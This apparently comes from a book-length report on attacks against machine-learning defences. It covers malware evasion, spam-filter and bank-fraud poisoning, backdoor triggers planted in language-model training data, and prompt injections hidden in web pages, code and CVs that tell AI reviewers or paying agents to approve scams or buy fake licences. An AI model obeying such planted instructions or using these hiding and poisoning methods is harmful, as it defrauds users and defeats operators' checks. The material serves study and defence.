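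A checking service gives its customers black-box access to many detectors without the risk of alerting a victim. A customer could easily make the 7.4 submissions that REPLICANT averaged. Limits on repeated attempts protect banks reasonably well, but they can't protect an antivirus company whose product anyone can install on a private computer.

The seizures are good evidence that criminals test malware against detectors before releasing it, but a seizure is not a conviction and doesn't show how often the tested files reached victims undetected. The seizures also don't show that the customers were attacking learned rules in particular, because a freshly encrypted file evades a list of known signatures just as well.

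Another service, Cruciferra, went on sale in autumn 2025, after the seizures. SC Media's *Sophisticated crypter service Cruciferra evades detection with advanced techniques* (2026) puts its price at $450 to $2,000 a month and reports that several unrelated groups have used it in dozens of campaigns. About a third of the observed campaigns targeted financial services and a quarter healthcare. Cruciferra combines more than 90 encryption routines in different ways. It also switches off security monitoring on the victim's computer by abusing flaws in legitimate drivers, a conventional software attack that does not depend on a model's errors. The report gives no success rate for these attempts.

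### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacks to a detector's training data, has a precise mathematical form. Write x for a file, y for its correct label and Δ(x) for all the altered versions of the file that the developer wants to protect against. Training looks for the model f that minimises the average, over all training files, of

max L(f(x′), y), for x′ in Δ(x)

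where L measures how wrong the model's answer is. In each round, an attack searches Δ(x) for the version that the model judges worst, and training then corrects the model on that version. The protection depends on what the developer puts into Δ(x) and on how thoroughly the attack searches it.

McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds with an attacker that had full access to the detector. Training on REPLICANT's attacks reduced REPLICANT's success rate to 9.9 percent and APG's to 16.3 percent, even though those detectors had not trained against APG. Training on APG's attacks was much less effective, leaving success rates of 35.6 percent for APG and 62.4 percent for REPLICANT. APG always picks the fragment that looks best at that moment, so it tends to reuse the same few and exposes the detector to only a small part of Δ(x). REPLICANT tries many poor combinations while it learns, which makes its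 attacks more useful for training.

The protection largely disappeared when the attacker acquired new material. When the researchers repeated the training with only half of the code fragments, REPLICANT's success rate fell to 8.7 percent, but it rose to 91.3 percent once they gave the attacker the other half. Nasr and colleagues found a similar limit in the Gmail study, where a model trained on small changes resisted changes of that size, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. A service such as Cruciferra, whose developers keep releasing new samples, is likely to produce malware that differs from what a detector trained on last year.

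Adversarial training also makes a detector less accurate when no one is attacking it. Magika's accuracy fell from 99 to 97 percent after training on ten-byte changes, and below 90 percent after training on fifteen-byte changes. Even the drop to 97 percent would triple the number of files sent to the wrong scanner by accident, and the researchers did not pursue this defence further. For the Android detectors, the average F1 score in the first month of use, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8.

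Over a three-year evaluation, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, averaging 29.5 against 26.7, but both had become badly outdated. Monthly retraining on new malware and new attacks raised the average to 49.0 and kept the simulated attackers' success rate below 1 percent. Those attackers used a fixed policy and did not learn from the updated detectors, so a real attacker would probably do better.

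Another objection to these defences is the extra computation they need, though some estimates exaggerate it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that adversarial training takes 8 to 12 times as long as normal training. The paper then counts this as extra computation in daily file scanning, but a model that took longer to train does not normally take longer to use. Defences that run a model on many modified copies of each file do add to daily scanning, and the paper estimates that they need 4 to 22 times the usual computation. The paper's own method needs less computation, but it let 34.4 percent of attacks through, compared with 28.6 percent for adversarial training. Both figures come from attacks on feature lists, so some of the successful attacks may not correspond to a working program.

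### Detectors that make different mistakes

After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center advised companies to check downloads on the network or mail server as well as on each computer, and developers to keep signatures and written rules alongside learned models. Skylight Cyber also recommended combining learned models with older methods. If two detectors each miss 10 percent of malware and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent gets past both. The second detector adds much less if both learned from similar data, because the same altered file may get past both.

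Commercial products seem to benefit from this variety. Košťál and Jureček cite a study in which 53.84 percent of the files from an attack tool called AMG evaded EMBER, but only 2.31 percent on average evaded commercial antivirus products. Another tool, MalwareTotal, evaded two commercial products more than 90 percent of the time, according to its developers, so variety doesn't guarantee protection. Such tests may underestimate the products, because the versions vendors provide for online comparison don't always analyze running programs the way customers' versions do.

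Gmail also had several layers of protection, but they depended on one another. Magika selected the specialised scanner for each file, so one misclassification could remove a second layer. The written rule about file extensions helped because it forced the researchers to send a file that many computers would not open properly. Sending doubtful files to two or three scanners would make Gmail less dependent on Magika but would require more computation.

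Software that monitors a program as it runs can detect harmful actions that packing and added text hid beforehand. Cruciferra's developers evidently take this threat seriously, since their service disables such monitoring before unpacking the malware. Checks elsewhere on the network would be harder to disable, because controlling one computer does not give the service control of the equipment that inspects that computer's traffic.

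## False feedback that teaches a filter the wrong rule

Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", so that it would let similar messages through. Google's Elie Bursztein described the campaigns in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) and wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups tried this regularly. He did not give the number of reports or say whether any attempt changed the filter.

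*The War Against Spam*, an older paper by three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains why these clicks matter. Gmail relied partly on users' clicks to count the spam and legitimate mail from each internet address and domain, and turned the counts into a reputation score. Messages from senders with a very low score went straight to the spam folder. The clicks also supplied examples to a program that learned new filtering rules. Honest users hardly ever opened their spam folders to correct mistakes, so a spammer with many accounts could supply a large share of all "not spam" reports.

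Microsoft claimed to have found the same trick at its mail service, Hotmail. In June 2010 it sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several companies, alleging that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen's argued the messages could not be spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox, though by Microsoft's account many of those users were fake.

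Other spammers hijacked real webmail accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described programs that controlled large collections of these accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. According to the paper, the false votes let the spammers' computers keep sending for longer.

None of this is a proven crime, and Microsoft's claims were allegations in a civil suit. Mizhen had agreed to pay $2 million to settle an earlier Microsoft suit, from 2003, but that suit concerned the spam itself. It is also hard to prove that any single report is false, because a user may want a message that everyone else considers junk.

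False feedback can also make a filter block legitimate mail. In a test, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1 percent of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular messages, which a company might do to hide a rival's offer. Bursztein shows a black-market post on how to use Google against a competitor.

### How a few false reports spread

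An invented filter shows how the attack works. For each word, the filter calculates a spam rate, the share of labelled messages containing the word that were spam. It blocks any message containing a word with a rate of 80 percent or more. Of the 1,000 labelled messages containing "jackpot", 900 were spam, so the word's rate is 90 percent.

A spammer sends "jackpot" messages to accounts he controls, opens their spam folders and marks the messages "not spam". When the filter next retrains, it counts each report as one more legitimate message containing the word. With S spam messages, H legitimate ones and n false reports, the spam rate becomes

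S / (S + H + n)

and it falls below a threshold t once n > S/t − (S + H). Here the spammer needs more than 900/0.8 − 1,000 = 125 reports.

| False reports | Spam rate of "jackpot" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | blocked |
| 50 | 85.7% | blocked |
| 125 | 80.0% | blocked |
| 126 | 79.9% | passes |

The spammer can now stop sending false reports, because honest users who don't report spam will continue the damage. Suppose 10,000 "jackpot" messages reach real inboxes and 40 percent of the recipients report them. If the service treats every unreported message as legitimate, the next retraining adds 4,000 messages labeled spam and 6,000 labeled legitimate, and the rate drops to 44 percent. Taylor and colleagues warn of this effect and say that Google selected its training messages carefully to limit it.

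The number of false reports a spammer needs depends on how many labelled messages containing the word the filter has already learned from. With a hundred times as many labelled messages in the same proportions, the spammer would need 12,501 false reports. For a new word that has appeared in only nine spam messages and one legitimate one, two would be enough. Spammers therefore do better to target something new, such as a newly registered web address, than a word the filter has been trained on for years.

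### Small thefts that a bank's model learns as normal

A thief can't label a fraudulent payment as legitimate, because the bank assigns the labels. But a fraud that nobody notices enters the training data as a legitimate payment, just as unreported spam enters a spam filter's data as legitimate mail. Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested how much a thief could steal this way. They used real bank payments from the same two periods as Carminati and colleagues' evasion tests, and added frauds, most of them artificial.

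The simulated thief can read the payments of 30 customers and make payments in their names. As in the evasion tests, he fits each payment to the victim's habits and tries it on a surrogate model. But if the surrogate rejects it, he lowers the amount and tries again instead of dropping the payment at once. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of these drafts. If the bank's detector flags a payment he submits, the bank protects that customer for the rest of the attack. If the payment passes, the bank's model learns from it at the next retraining, one or two weeks later, and the thief tries a larger amount.

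Each undetected fraud also enters the customer's payment history, which the bank uses in its risk score. A customer who usually pays 80 euros at a time now appears to pay more, so the next theft looks less unusual. The experiments did not include a bank that never retrains, so they can't show how much of the thief's later success came from the altered model and how much from the altered history.

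The attacks lasted two months. In the black-box test, the thief knew nothing about the detector but had the older payment data for training his surrogate. In the grey-box test, he also knew which features the bank used and how often it retrained. With either level of knowledge, he took between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. In the white-box test, he knew everything, never triggered an alarm and took up to €1,029,231, or about €34,000 per victim.

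The table shows how much the thief took when he raised his demands fastest and the bank retrained every two weeks. "Protected" means the bank used the researchers' countermeasure.

| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, protected | White-box | White-box, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Random forest plus a search for unusual payments | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
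| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| Support vector machine (another weighted sum) | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

Paladini and colleagues used a form of adversarial training as a countermeasure. They created artificial frauds by taking random honest payments, keeping the amount and time, and changing details that a thief would struggle to copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. They then trained the detector on the artificial frauds it had missed.

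They report that this reduced the stolen money by "up to 100%". With retraining every two weeks, the thief got nothing in five of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and limited knowledge, four with XGBoost and one with the random forest. Against the thief who knew everything, the reduction was 18 to 84 percent. In one black-box test of the detector that also searched for unusual payments, the loss rose by 31.89 percent, from €46,622 to €61,491, although the paper's introduction lists that figure as a reduction.

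The countermeasure works mainly by stopping the first frauds. In the unprotected black-box tests, the amount stolen each week roughly doubled or grew faster against four of the six detectors. If thefts double every week for eight weeks, the first two weeks account for about 1 percent of the total, so an early alarm prevents almost all of the loss. Once a fraud has passed, the countermeasure helps much less. It also increased false alarms by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly stops 5 percent of honest payments would then wrongly stop between 5.7 and 9.1 percent.

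In these tests, Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a victim only if its detector flags a payment, but someone who loses thousands of euros over two months will probably complain. The bank could then relabel the earlier payments as fraud, and the model would learn the right rule from them. The thief also trained his surrogate on the same bank's data, as in the evasion tests, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

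### A second model that watches for change

Researchers have proposed adding a second model, called a drift detector, to choose which new files a malware detector should learn from when it is retrained. The drift detector flags files that differ from the original training data, and a human analyst inspects the most unusual ones. An attacker then needs malware that the malware detector classifies as harmless and the drift detector does not flag as unusual.

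Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this combination at the University of Toronto in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). In most of their tests, the analyst could inspect 500 of the 6,212 Windows files or 500 of the 4,103 Android files. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training files and used them to calculate one set of changes that would make any malicious file look harmless.

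To poison the model, the attacker made the same changes to harmless programs and got those programs into the training data. They were correctly labeled "harmless", so a check of the labels would have found nothing wrong. The retrained model linked the changes with harmless programs and accepted malware that had them too. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor and the feature that activates it a trigger.

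Against the malware detector alone, larger changes generally worked better. In one series of tests on Windows files, the smallest changes got 77.7 percent of malware through without poisoning and 85.5 percent after the detector had learned from 1,000 poisoned files. The largest changes got all of it through without poisoning, so an attacker who could make them didn't need to poison the detector.

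CADE, one of the two drift detectors that Yang and colleagues tested, altered this pattern. It arranges files on a kind of map where similar files lie close together, and measures how far a new file is from the centre of the harmless group. Very large changes to malware placed it far from that centre, so CADE was more likely to select it for inspection.

Adding more poisoned files could also backfire. CADE's model has to keep different files apart on its map, and with little room near the centre, it pushed the files with the trigger outwards. In one test on Windows files, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance from the centre. In a larger version of the model, which had more room, the distance hardly changed.

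The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmless and malicious files. A file deep on the harmless side counts as typical, even if it resembles no real program. Large changes that led CADE to flag malware could therefore help it get past Transcendent. An attacker who doesn't know which drift detector a company uses can't be sure whether a stronger attack will help. The poisoning tests were harsher than real conditions in one respect, because every file added at retraining came from the attacker.

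### Why 250 documents can be enough

In the spam example, the attacker needed more false reports as the filter's honest data about the word grew. Earlier researchers made a similar assumption about language models and measured poisoned text as a percentage of all training text. This implied that the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they learn from the most text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

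The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If success had depended on the percentage, the attack on the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase hardly appears anywhere else. As with the new word in the spam example, almost no honest data contradicts the false association, however much text on other subjects the model is trained on. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

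In another experiment, closer to what a criminal might want, they further trained a finished chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These tests don't show that criminals have poisoned a language model, or that they could profit from it, since a fraudster gains nothing from making a model produce gibberish. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves and did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a public assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

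Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that getting any page into the training data is harder for attackers than writing enough pages. To make money, a fraudster would also need a model that makes a valuable decision, such as approving a refund, and a way to put the trigger in its input.

### Deciding which reports to trust

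A mail service can make false reporting harder by limiting each user's influence on the filter. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each further report from the same person. If the invented filter counts one report per account, the spammer needs 126 accounts. That is a modest number for the people Taylor and colleagues describe, who can open thousands of accounts automatically and pay others to solve the CAPTCHAs.

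Weighting reporters by reputation makes this attack harder still. If a report from a new account counts for a tenth of one from an established user, the spammer needs 1,251 new accounts. But a hijacked account keeps its owner's reputation, so 126 hijacked accounts would still be enough. The mail security company Cloudmark built its filter around a measure of reporters' reputation and aims to judge a message from the first few reports. This stops new spam quickly, but it gives each trusted reporter a lot of influence, which makes those accounts worth stealing.

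Delaying retraining gives the service time to find and close fake accounts before the filter learns from them. But real attacks move fast, and Taylor and colleagues write that a phishing campaign against one bank's customers can change hourly. A service could act at once on reports of spam and wait before accepting "not spam" reports, but a company's rivals could then get its honest mail blocked for a while. Bursztein advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

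In the Milan study, retraining every two weeks instead of every week generally made little difference. The exception was the neural network facing a thief with full knowledge, who took €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining, nearly twice as much as with retraining every two weeks. Unless someone finds the frauds in the meantime, delaying retraining leaves the false labels in place, and the model learns the same wrong rule a week later.

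Testing a retrained model on trusted data is a more direct check. Bursztein suggests keeping a "golden" set of carefully chosen attacks and normal content, and releasing the model only if it judges them correctly. This works well against attacks that damage the whole filter, but it can miss narrow ones. If five of 10,000 trusted messages contain "jackpot", the poisoned filter's accuracy on the set falls by just 0.05 percentage points. Paladini and colleagues make a similar point about banks, where poisoning affects only the chosen victims and may be too slow to show up in overall performance.

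Bursztein also recommends running the old and new models on the same traffic and comparing their decisions. This should reveal the invented attack more clearly, because the new model would pass a large group of messages that the old one blocked, all containing the same word. An engineer would still have to decide whether the old model had been wrong about them. The comparison also works only if the old model is clean, so a patient attacker could spread the false reports over many retrainings to keep each change small.

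Anthropic points out that developers of language models have one advantage over the attacker, because the attacker has to write the poisoned documents first and the developer can then search the data and test the finished model for as long as necessary. But the developer has to find 250 documents in hundreds of billions of words or word fragments without knowing the trigger, and the model will behave normally in ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

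## Scam advertisements that give orders to the automated reviewer

When a language model is the reviewer, an attacker can try to influence the decision at once by putting instructions in the material under review, whereas a spammer who files false reports has to wait until the filter retrains. In December 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page with 24 such attempts, all meant to make an automated advertisement checker approve it. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes the page in detail.

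### The military glasses page

The page advertised "military" glasses with a fake special discount and invented reader comments. Clicking the discount brought up a "Buy Now" button that led to an outside shop. An advertising network that checks such pages with a language model should reject this one. The scammer used hidden text to tell the model that new instructions had replaced its old ones and that a compliance team had already cleared the advertisement, then repeated the desired verdict.

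Some copies of the text had a font size of zero, some were transparent or matched the background colour, and others lay far outside the visible part of the screen. Other copies were in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display. A script assembled some of the text after the page had loaded and a delay had passed, so a scanner that read the page immediately would miss it. The scammer also used lookalike letters from other alphabets, encoded text and several languages to get past filters that search for suspicious phrases. Labels in the code named the methods, which suggests that somebody worked through a list of known tricks.

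Each extra copy of the instruction gives the scammer another chance. If each copy worked 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 24 would work in 21 percent of reviews. The copies are not independent, however, because the same model reads them all, and detecting one could lead it to treat the whole page as suspicious. About three quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one injected instruction.

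Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed advertisement checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt. A later summary, AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*, nevertheless calls it the first documented case of prompt injection defeating a commercial moderation system. Unit 42 may have encouraged the mistake by calling the case a "bypass" in one of its headings.

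### Why a model follows text it should be judging

The operator's software prepares a page for review by adding its contents to the end of the operator's instructions, such as "decide whether this advertisement breaks our rules". The model processes the combined text as a single sequence of words and word fragments, which contains no reliable marker of where the instructions end and the page begins.

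Developers add labels that show whether a passage comes from the operator, a user or an outside document. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent a passage's source, and found that this depends on how the text sounds instead of on its label. A command on a web page can therefore have the same effect as a real request if it is worded like one. In one test, the researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 60 percent of the time against leading models, but almost never without the forged reasoning.

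The invented bank's detector applies fixed weights to the numbers that describe a payment. No amount in euros can change the weight of a foreign address, so a thief has to alter the payment until it scores like an honest one. The scam page, by contrast, can keep its fake discount and comments, because its hidden text is meant to change the question that the model answers.

Prompt injection also requires no mathematics. The scammer doesn't need to build a surrogate model or search for the threshold, and can paste the same text into the next page. But a scammer who can't test the checker has little idea whether a particular sentence will work.

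### Tests on models that judge web pages

Phishing detection resembles advertisement review because the model has to judge content that a criminal wrote. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built login pages that imitated ten well-known brands. They placed 25 different messages in eight positions on each page, which produced 2,000 versions, and asked four models from 2025 whether each version was phishing. The models recognised all the pages without a message as phishing.

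The table shows how often the messages worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model classified the page as harmless, refused to answer or gave an answer the software could not use. The last column shows how many of 250 ordinary websites the defended model wrongly classified as phishing.

| Model | Simple instructions | Detailed instructions | With the researchers' defence | False alarms with the defence |
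|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

The most effective messages were false statements, such as a claim that the page belonged to a university's security training. With simple instructions, they worked 58.3 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3 percent on Grok 4 Fast. Even a model that never followed instructions on the page could treat such a statement as evidence. The scam page's claim about a compliance team was partly an attempt of this kind.

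The test pages were easy to recognise because they combined famous brands with meaningless web addresses, so attacks might work more often with less obvious scams. Counting refusals as successes, however, overstates the risk, because an operator who passes unclear answers to a human reviewer loses some time but doesn't approve the scam. The researchers also added messages to 25 real phishing sites, where attacks on GPT-5 worked 52 percent of the time with simple instructions and 8.9 percent with the defence, a worse result than on the test pages. Attacks on the other three models with the defence worked 20 to 48 percent of the time, less often for each model than on the test pages.

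### How common hidden instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden or visible instructions to AI systems, using nearly 4,000 typical phrases, and reviewed the matches. They confirmed about 15,300 such instructions on 11,700 pages, including some found through two search engines for internet servers. The main search found 9,676 of those pages, or about eight in every million addresses.

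Few of the instructions look like fraud. The researchers sorted them by purpose, with some in more than one group:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
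| Stealing data | 13 |

The most common wording is a request for random numbers. The websites' own operators wrote about four fifths of the instructions found in the main search, and many of these operators apparently wanted to keep AI programs from copying their content.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received the page as plain text had the highest rate, 8 percent.

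These rates are far below those in the phishing experiment, probably because Koide and colleagues wrote their messages to mislead a phishing detector, while Khodayari and colleagues used messages they had found on the web, many of them crude, and asked for a summary instead of a verdict. A scammer who writes for a particular kind of reviewer may therefore succeed much more than 8 percent of the time.

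Google reported in April 2026 on a similar search of a public web archive, which stores two to three billion pages a month. Google found 32 percent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no totals. Most attempts appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

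These searches count texts rather than crimes. A fraud succeeds only if the writer seeks a dishonest gain, an AI system with some authority reads the page, and the system makes a wrong decision that benefits the writer. The searches show the text, so we can only guess at the writer's intention. The counts also depend heavily on repetition, since two websites accounted for 1,463 pages that told AI systems to write a story.

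The searches also miss some attacks. They matched known phrases, so they could overlook unusual wording, other languages and text inside pictures. They could not reach pages behind a login, and a scammer can show the hidden text only to visitors that look like an AI reviewer. The real number of frauds could therefore be higher or lower than the totals.

### Messages to security scanners

Programmers download ready-made software components from npm, a public registry. In November 2025 Koi Security, which sells software scanners, described a malicious component disguised as an extension of a popular code-checking tool. The code contained an instruction to forget everything and accept the code as legitimate. The program never used this instruction, so its author probably wrote it for AI scanners. When a programmer installed the component, it sent passwords and access keys from the computer to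 the attacker.

Koi Security does not know whether the sentence fooled any scanner, but the sentence did lead its own scanner to flag the component. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software risks, shows that researchers had recognised malicious code in the component by 20 February 2024. It stayed available because npm did not remove it, and Koi Security found that warnings in such databases covered only an older version. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads, but this is a poor guide to the number of victims because one user or automated system may download a component many times.

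Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports another attempt, from March 2026. Cloudflare runs small programs for its customers and checks them for abuse. It found that one of the programs relaying internet traffic contained thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages. The company then added similar notices to 100 programs it knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models in 18,400 calls.

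A few notices sometimes helped the attacker. Up to 20 of them lowered one inexpensive model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent. Where notices made up less than 1 percent of a file, the models detected an average of 53 percent of the programs, compared with 67 percent of programs without notices. Large numbers of notices tended to make detection more likely, and the models detected 99 percent of the programs when notices made up more than a quarter of the file.

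File size may partly explain this last result, which Cloudflare presents as evidence that subtle notices work best. A few notices make up less than 1 percent of a file only if the file is large, and the models detected only 12 to 18 percent of malicious programs over three megabytes, with or without notices. An attacker may gain more by burying the harmful lines in a lot of ordinary code than by writing to the reviewer.

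Cloudflare recommends removing comments, the notes programmers leave in code, before a model reads the code. This takes little effort and is safe, because comments don't affect what a program does. But it would not have removed the sentence in the npm component, because the author had stored it as program data. A scanner would also have to look for text the program never uses.

### Hidden text in job applications

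Employers also use language models to screen job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector found hidden text meant to influence automated screening in 2,030 of them, about 1 percent.

In more than 90 percent of these CVs, the hidden text listed extra skills or work experience and contained no command. Applicants had written it, for example, in white letters on a white page. Only about 140 CVs, or seven in 10,000, contained hidden instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment, because older software also searched for them. In the data set that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent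 in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025.

The true number of cases might be lower than Zhang and colleagues' estimate, which they call a lower bound, or considerably higher. In their manual checks, about 14 percent of the detector's alarms were false, which would reduce the 2,030 cases to about 1,750. They also inspected 100 CVs that had raised no alarm and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects 1 or 2 percent of CVs.

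General-purpose detectors look for commands, but a hidden list of skills reads exactly like a visible one, so a detector has to check whether the text is hidden. Of the three general-purpose detectors that the researchers tested, one found only 5 percent of the manipulated CVs and another found 7 percent. The third found 87 percent but flagged so many honest applicants that fewer than one in 100 of its alarms was correct.

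### Defences for a reviewer that only judges

An operator can start by having software open the page in a browser and give the model only what a human visitor would see, as a picture or as text. This would remove most of the scam page's 24 attempts. About 87 percent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were also invisible. The operator still needs separate software to inspect the page's code, which may contain evidence of fraud, such as a command that sends buyers to another website.

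Some instructions would get through because people rarely notice them, even though they are visible. Visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 percent, and one example was in the small print at the bottom of a page. Koide and colleagues found that models with better vision were better at reading faint text in a picture, which made this kind of attack easier.

If the model must read the page's code, preserving its structure may help because it can show that a passage is hidden. In the summary trials, models followed 3.9 percent of the planted instructions when given plain text and 1.1 percent when given the code. Part of that drop occurred because the code was often too long for the model, and about a fifth of the trials with code ended in an error. Structure is also an unreliable clue. In the phishing tests, the models had both the code and a picture of the page,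 yet messages in invisible parts of the code generally worked better than visible ones.

The operator can also compare the two versions and treat a difference as a warning. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors uses a model to compare a picture of each CV with the text that software extracts from it. About 93 percent of its alarms were correct, but the check took 25 seconds per CV. A simpler method, which checks font sizes and colours before asking a model about suspicious passages, took 1.4 seconds and was right 86 percent of the time. Many false alarms came from decorative text and remnants of file conversion.

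Ordinary web pages contain a lot of harmless hidden text, such as closed menus and descriptions of pictures for blind visitors, so flagging all of it would cause many false alarms. An advertising network could reduce false alarms by looking for hidden text about the review itself. Some instructions to AI programs can be legitimate, such as a newspaper's request not to copy its articles, but an honest advertiser has no reason to hide a message saying that its advertisement has passed review.

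A scammer who writes instructions to the automated reviewer must either hide them or leave them visible. Software can detect hidden text by comparing the text in the file with the text on screen, while a human reader may notice visible text. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes this dilemma for job applications, and in its test every instruction that escaped the detector was visible. The dilemma is weaker for a scam page, because its visitors have little reason to read the small print and no duty to report it.

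Barach also recommends enclosing the applicant's text between markers and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. In the test, this stopped every attack, whereas filters alone let 16.7 percent through. But Barach used a simulated model that was programmed to treat text between the markers as data, so the test's design largely determined the result. Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that real models don't follow such boundaries reliably. The defence that Koide and colleagues tested included markers that an attacker could not predict. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 almost to zero but left Llama 4 Maverick open to most of them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that developers can't solve this problem once and for all.

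A reviewer that only judges advertisements is easier to contain than an agent that can spend money, because its operator can limit its answers to "approve", "reject" and "unsure". The software should send anything else, including a refusal or garbled text, to a person. Otherwise a scammer could get an advertisement through by making the reviewer fail. Limiting the answers doesn't prevent a wrong approval, which may put a scam in front of thousands of people.

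The operator can make approval depend on facts from outside the page. Koide and colleagues gave their models a list of well-known brands' web addresses, so the models could check a page's claim to represent a company against an independent record. An advertising network could similarly check how long the advertiser's website has existed, who pays for the advertisement and whether earlier buyers have complained. Faking those records takes a scammer more time and money than changing the text on a page.

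## Hidden instructions to AI agents that can pay

A scammer whose advertisement gets past an automated reviewer still needs people to buy. If the visitor is an AI agent with access to money, the scammer can use the page to instruct the agent to pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns aimed at agents. One told coding agents to buy a software licence key for $3, and the other presented a copy of a cryptocurrency service as the original.

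### From a search result to a payment

The first campaign targeted agents that write software, which often search the web for an explanation when a program fails. The scammer had filled a fake documentation page with search terms for an invented software library, and the page reached the top of the search results. The scammer also had ten projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that linked to similar pages. Judging by their names, some offered to watch for new trainers, book restaurant tables or apply for visas, errands that people might give to an agent.

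Text placed outside the visible part of the page told the agent that it could fix the error by buying a developer licence. The page repeated the offer in structured data, the standard format websites use to give search engines a product's name and price. Zscaler suggests that some agents give this format more weight than ordinary text, but its test did not compare the two.

An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer's wallet. If it paid in ether, the page generated and displayed a fake key. The agent could then report that it had bought the licence, and a programmer who noticed a $3 charge for a software key would have little reason to dispute it. Unlike the page for military glasses, this one presented the payment as a step in the model's task instead of changing the task.

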